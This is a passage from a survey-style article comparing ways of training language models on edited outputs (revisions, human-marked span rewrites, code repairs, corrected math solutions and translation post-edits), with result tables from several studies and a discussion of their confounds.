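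In both the June and August versions, DPO on independent answers made the model worse, by 5.00 points in June and 3.10 in August. SFT on independent answers improved the model more than SFT on revisions did, with gains of 2.45 points against 0.65 in June and 5.05 against 2.70 in August. The June result for SFT on revisions may be a copying error, because it exactly matches the result for ranked samples, including the average over all 18 passes and the standard deviation. The August figures don't have this problem.

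Since SFT ignores the draft, a fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo may be a better text to imitate than an improved version of a weaker model's answer. SFT on revisions also made the model's AlpacaEval answers 6,108 characters longer on average, which suggests that the model often failed to stop. The researchers cut training answers off at 512 tokens, so some had no ending for the model to learn from.

### Why the independent answers did harm

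DPO on GPT-4-turbo's independent answers made Llama worse. Those answers should have helped if the quality of the chosen answers matters most in DPO, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the irrelevant differences in these pairs. They argue that most differences between a draft and its revision are improvements, whereas many differences between two separately written answers are not. The probabilities of held-out answers changed in much the same way whether the model trained on revisions or on independent answers, so it was learning to separate better answers from worse ones in both cases.

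Huang and Goyal saw something similar in LLaMA-3.2-1B. When they trained it with Gemma's answer always marked as better than Mistral's, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model chose between the same answers, the win rate rose to 20.0%. They then had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between LLaMA's answers before and after training. Only 23% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as accuracy or helpfulness, when Gemma's answer was always chosen, compared with 34% when the reward model chose.

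Still, style may not explain all of the revisions' advantage in the CLAIR experiment. GPT-4-turbo had instructions on what to improve and had to reason about the improvements before writing the revisions, but it received only the prompt for the independent answers. Nobody compared the quality of the two sets, so some of the advantage could come from the revision instructions.

The revisions were also hardly minimal, since they differed from the drafts almost as much as two of Llama's own answers differed from each other. The experiment therefore compares heavily revised drafts with gold rewrites, so it provides little evidence about the effect of one-word corrections.

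The results also depend on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers without knowing the correct ones, ranked samples raised the win rate by 7.63 points with APO-down, independent answers by 6.99 with SFT, and revisions by only 5.08 with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because it has known answers and took few enough resources to run on every saved model.

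Even on MixEval-Hard, the improvement from revisions was uneven. Over half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The best model trained on independent answers scored higher than the revision-trained one on both groups of mathematics questions, though the two groups had only 38 questions in total.

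### Passages that people marked and the model rewrote

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) compared edits of different sizes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. One question asked for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. The answers became training data as follows:

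1. An annotator read two answers to a question and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. For each passage they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and at the end they chose the better answer.
2. Llama received an answer with this feedback and rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. It produced a complete new version of the answer at each step.
3. An automatic check based on edit distance rejected sequences in which a step changed several places at once, and Llama tried again.
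4. Each version and the one after it formed a preference pair, with the later version as the better one.

Annotators made 1,303 edits across 277 answers, or 4.7 per answer. The full procedure took them 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds they needed just to choose the better one. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because choosing already requires people to read closely and think of reasons. The full procedure yields about ten preference pairs, compared with one from choosing alone, although the researchers warn that those pairs may not all be equally useful.

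When the annotators all worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues consider these results compatible, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well accept someone else's marks. The low agreement on passages also means that one person's edits leave many passages unchanged that another would have changed.

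The edits were probably not small. The highlights averaged 79 words and covered about 115,000 words in total, so a single step could rewrite a whole paragraph. In one answer about a disappointing plate of nachos, the model replaced a remark about toppings with two longer sentences on why an even spread of toppings matters.

CH-Wang and colleagues compared the trained models by Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses. People judged 263 comparisons and GPT-4 judged 2,898.

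| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on cumulative rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ranked answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Draft and cumulative rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single steps, sampled from the whole sequence | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

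A 169-point lead, like the one between the last model and the model trained on ranked answers, means winning about 73% of comparisons. A 22-point lead, like the one between all single steps and cumulative rewrites, means winning about 53%. The differences among the last three rows are not statistically significant with either human judges or GPT-4. The human judges covered only 40 prompts, with about a dozen comparisons for each pair of models. By their judgments, even the model trained on first edits was not clearly worse than the best one, although it was by GPT-4's.

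The most informative comparison is between the first edit and the sampled single steps. Both sets have 277 pairs and change one passage per pair, yet the sampled steps scored 95 points higher with human judges and 167 higher with GPT-4. Because Llama worked from left to right, the first edit always fixed the earliest marked fault, while the sampled steps covered faults throughout the answers. The sampled steps also did about as well as cumulative rewrites, which changed several times as many passages. In this experiment, the variety of the edits seems to have mattered more than their size, much as Joshi and He found with edits for classifiers.

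SFT on the cumulative rewrites did not improve the model's score. It used only 277 texts, all written by the model itself, so they may have contained little new information. Preference training on edited pairs started from this SFT model, while training on ranked answers started from the original model. This could have given the edited pairs a small advantage, even though the two starting models scored about the same.

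The training loss also differed. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts, which was DPO for ranked answers and APO-down for all the edited pairs. DPO on the single steps could make the model degenerate completely. APO-down was the worst method for GPT-4-turbo's revisions on the June questions, but that reviser was much stronger than the model being trained. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model revised its own answers and had already learned to imitate the results, so raising their probability further may have had little value.

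None of these texts is a gold rewrite, so the experiment can compare one edit with many, but it can't compare either with an independently written answer. The edited pairs contain the annotators' reasons and are also closer together in text, so either difference could explain their advantage over ranked answers.

### Repaired programs

Researchers can check a correction to code by running it. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write programming tasks, solutions and tests. When a solution failed, GPT-4o received the error messages and revised the code, up to five times. The share of solutions that passed rose from 36.7% to 67.5%. Each preference pair consisted of the final working program and one of its earlier, failing versions. Filtering out pairs that differed only in things like comments or variable names left 59,302 pairs.

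They compared these repairs with Code-Optimise, an existing method that samples many separate solutions to a task and pairs those that pass the tests with those that fail. GPT-4o wrote the solutions for both methods. The table shows average scores over nine coding tests. The ordinary loss is DPO for the first two models and DPO plus an SFT loss on the working program for the other two.

| Model | Before training | Separate solutions, ordinary loss | Repairs, ordinary loss | Repairs, masked loss |
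|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct | 45.5 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | – | 34.9 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | 48.9 | 42.7 | 56.3 |

Repairs brought no improvement with an ordinary loss, and on the last two models they did clearly worse than separate solutions. With the masked loss, repairs did best on every model. As with CLAIR, the edited pairs showed an advantage only with a suitable objective.

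The masked loss counts every token of the working program but only the changed lines of the failing one. If $y_w$ is the working program and $m_l$ is the changed lines of the failing program, training widens

$$\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(m_l)\big]$$

where $g$ again measures how far training has raised a log-probability. Unlike in plain DPO, the code before the first change doesn't cancel out, so the model can lower its loss by making the whole working program more likely. The method is therefore close to imitating the repaired program while penalising the faulty lines.

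The results of plain SFT fit this reading. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, SFT on the repaired programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder's average from 63.6% to 80.4%, and the masked loss raised it to 81.9%. For CodeQwen, SFT raised the average from 77.7% to 80.8%, and the masked loss raised it to 82.2%. Imitation alone thus accounted for about 92% of Qwen2.5-Coder's improvement and 69% of CodeQwen's, and learning from the contrast between the two versions added the smaller remainder.

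Using only the changed lines of the failing program helped. When Wu and colleagues added one or two lines of context around those lines, CodeQwen's average fell from 82.2% to 76.4%. But when they also restricted the working program to its changed lines, the model lost its basic ability to write code. Ren and colleagues, in contrast, got their best results from a loss on the changed tokens alone. One possible reason for the disagreement is the learning rate, which for Wu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models was 50 times the one that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used.

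Wu and colleagues used the masked loss only on repairs, so the lead of repairs over the separate solutions in Code-Optimise reflects both the data and the loss. The tasks probably differed too. The clearest practical advantage of repairs is that they need fewer generations. Wu and colleagues estimate about ten calls to GPT-4o for each repaired pair, while Code-Optimise samples 100 solutions per problem.

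### Corrected solutions in mathematics

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) compared a strong model's own solutions with its corrections of a weaker model's mistakes. The strong model (the teacher) was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the weaker models (the students) were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each student attempted about 395,000 problems five times each, and the researchers kept the problems it got wrong at least once.

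For each of these, the teacher received one wrong attempt. It wrote a short reflection on the mistake, copied the attempt up to the first wrong step and continued correctly from there. Its instructions depended on how the student had failed:

- If the student failed often and nearly always with the same wrong answer, the teacher looked for different ways to break that line of reasoning.
- If the student failed often but with varying answers, the teacher wrote complete, structured solutions.
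- If the student failed only occasionally, the teacher made a minimal fix.

The teacher wrote five corrections per problem. The researchers discarded any with a wrong final answer and, from the rest, chose the one whose first eight sentences after the error had the highest average log-probability under the student model. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) throughout. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with one training example per problem.

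| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solutions | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Corrections suited to the failure, chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Corrections suited to the failure, chosen by probability | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Minimal corrections for every failure, chosen by probability | 72.9 | – |

The last row is the most direct comparison of minimal edits with gold rewrites in these experiments, and the edits scored 3.0 points lower. They did worse than the teacher's own solutions on four of the five tests, with the largest gap on GSM8K (77.5% against 84.0%). Corrections suited to the failure did better, but many of them were closer to rewrites, since the teacher could change its approach or start over.

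The training input is a serious confound. In 90% of the corrected examples, it contained the problem and the student's own wrong attempt, and the student learned to produce the reflection and the correction. Training therefore mostly taught the student to repair an existing solution, which is a different skill from solving a problem unaided. This could explain why the result differs from that of *InT*, where one-step replacements beat whole rewrites and the training text left out the wrong steps.

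Randomly chosen corrections beat the teacher's own solutions by only 0.7 and 0.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the full method three times on a larger dataset, the averages had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3, so a single run can't establish a difference this small. Choosing corrections by probability added another 2.4 and 1.0 points, which agrees with the evidence that models learn better from text close to their own. But nobody tried choosing among several of the teacher's own solutions by probability, so the full method's lead over those solutions may come more from selection than from correction.

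Minimal corrections in mathematics are also hard to write well. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had models rewrite a correct reference solution so that it differed from a student's attempt only by the changes needed to make the attempt correct. Even with the reference, only 69.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-72B's versions were correct, although the other models did better.

### Old post-edits for a new translation model

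Translation companies have large stores of post-edits, but the drafts usually came from systems they no longer use. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits could still improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. They used about 24,000 post-edits of English-to-Hindi translations, filtered for improvements in style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the model's translations on seven points, including accuracy, style and fluency.

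| Training method | Change in share of translations passing all seven checks |
|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +1.8 points |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +0.6 |
| APO-down with protection for the model's own translations | +7.4 |
| StalePO, which also limits drift at each token | +14.9 |

The data was the same in every row, so the differences come from the objective. SFT and DPO gained almost nothing from the edits, even though the edits evidently contained useful information. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the post-edits were better than the new model's translations in style but worse in most other ways, so the model should learn the direction of the change without copying the result. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the translations found a gain of 13.8 points for StalePO. But the share passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points in Claude's ratings and 3.5 in the translators'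 ratings. On unfiltered English-to-Turkish edits, StalePO gained only 4.6 points.

These post-edits clearly show the effect of anchoring. About 55% were closer in wording to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. Anchoring also distorts evaluation, because a test that measures similarity to edited text can give a model a higher score for learning to translate like the old system. When Dhaipule and colleagues used post-edits as the reference translations, SFT raised the BLEU score by 8.4 points, while StalePO lowered it by 1.0.

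Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, found a related problem with SFT. Training on post-edits alone also raised the probability of the original machine translations, which the model never saw in training, presumably because the two versions share so much text. SFT hardly changed which version the model was more likely to produce, whereas preference training widened the probability gap in favour of the post-edit. Neither translation experiment included independent translations of the same sentences, so they show which objectives suit edits but not whether edits are better than rewrites.

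### The experiments side by side

The last three rows are for experiments covered in earlier sections. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Who revised | How much changed | Objective | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, chat | GPT-4-turbo | 1,108 characters for revisions, 1,607 for independent answers | Best of five for each set | Revisions +7.65, independent answers +2.45 (+5.95 and +5.05 on newer questions) | Only the revisions came with instructions to improve clarity, accuracy and engagement |
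| CH-Wang and colleagues, questions about documents | The model itself, from human marks | One marked passage, or all of them (4.7 on average) | APO-down for edits, DPO for ranked answers | Sampled single steps 1620, cumulative rewrites 1612, ranked answers 1465 | No gold rewrites, and only the edits used the annotators' reasons |
| Wu and colleagues, code | GPT-4o, from error messages | At most 20 faulty lines | Masked DPO for repairs, ordinary DPO for separate solutions | Repairs 48.8, separate solutions 44.8 (DeepSeek-Coder) | The loss changed along with the data |
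| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The faulty reasoning only, or a whole new solution | SFT | Minimal corrections 72.9, teacher's own solutions 75.9 (Llama) | Most corrected examples included the wrong attempt in the input |
| Dhaipule and colleagues, translation | Human post-editors | About 43 edits per 100 words | Several, on the same edits | StalePO +14.9, SFT +1.8, DPO −0.4 | No independent translations, and the drafts came from an older system |
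| Guo and colleagues (FIGA), general requests | ChatGPT, with a reference answer | About 39 edits for revisions, 76 for reference answers | Weighted imitation of added tokens | Revisions 34.9, reference answers 31.1 | The loss treats every difference as a correction |
| Yakovleva and colleagues, reasoning instructions | A program or GPT-5 | Fewer than two tokens per edit, or a full answer by GPT-5 | SFT on edited tokens or on full answers | Similar success at following instructions, but 57% of olympiad problems solved after edits and 43% after full answers | The edited reasoning was mostly the model's own |
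| Yang and colleagues (InT), mathematics | The model itself, with a reference solution | One step, or a whole solution | SFT, then GRPO | One-step replacements 34.9, whole rewrites 28.7 | The one-step texts stopped at the correction |
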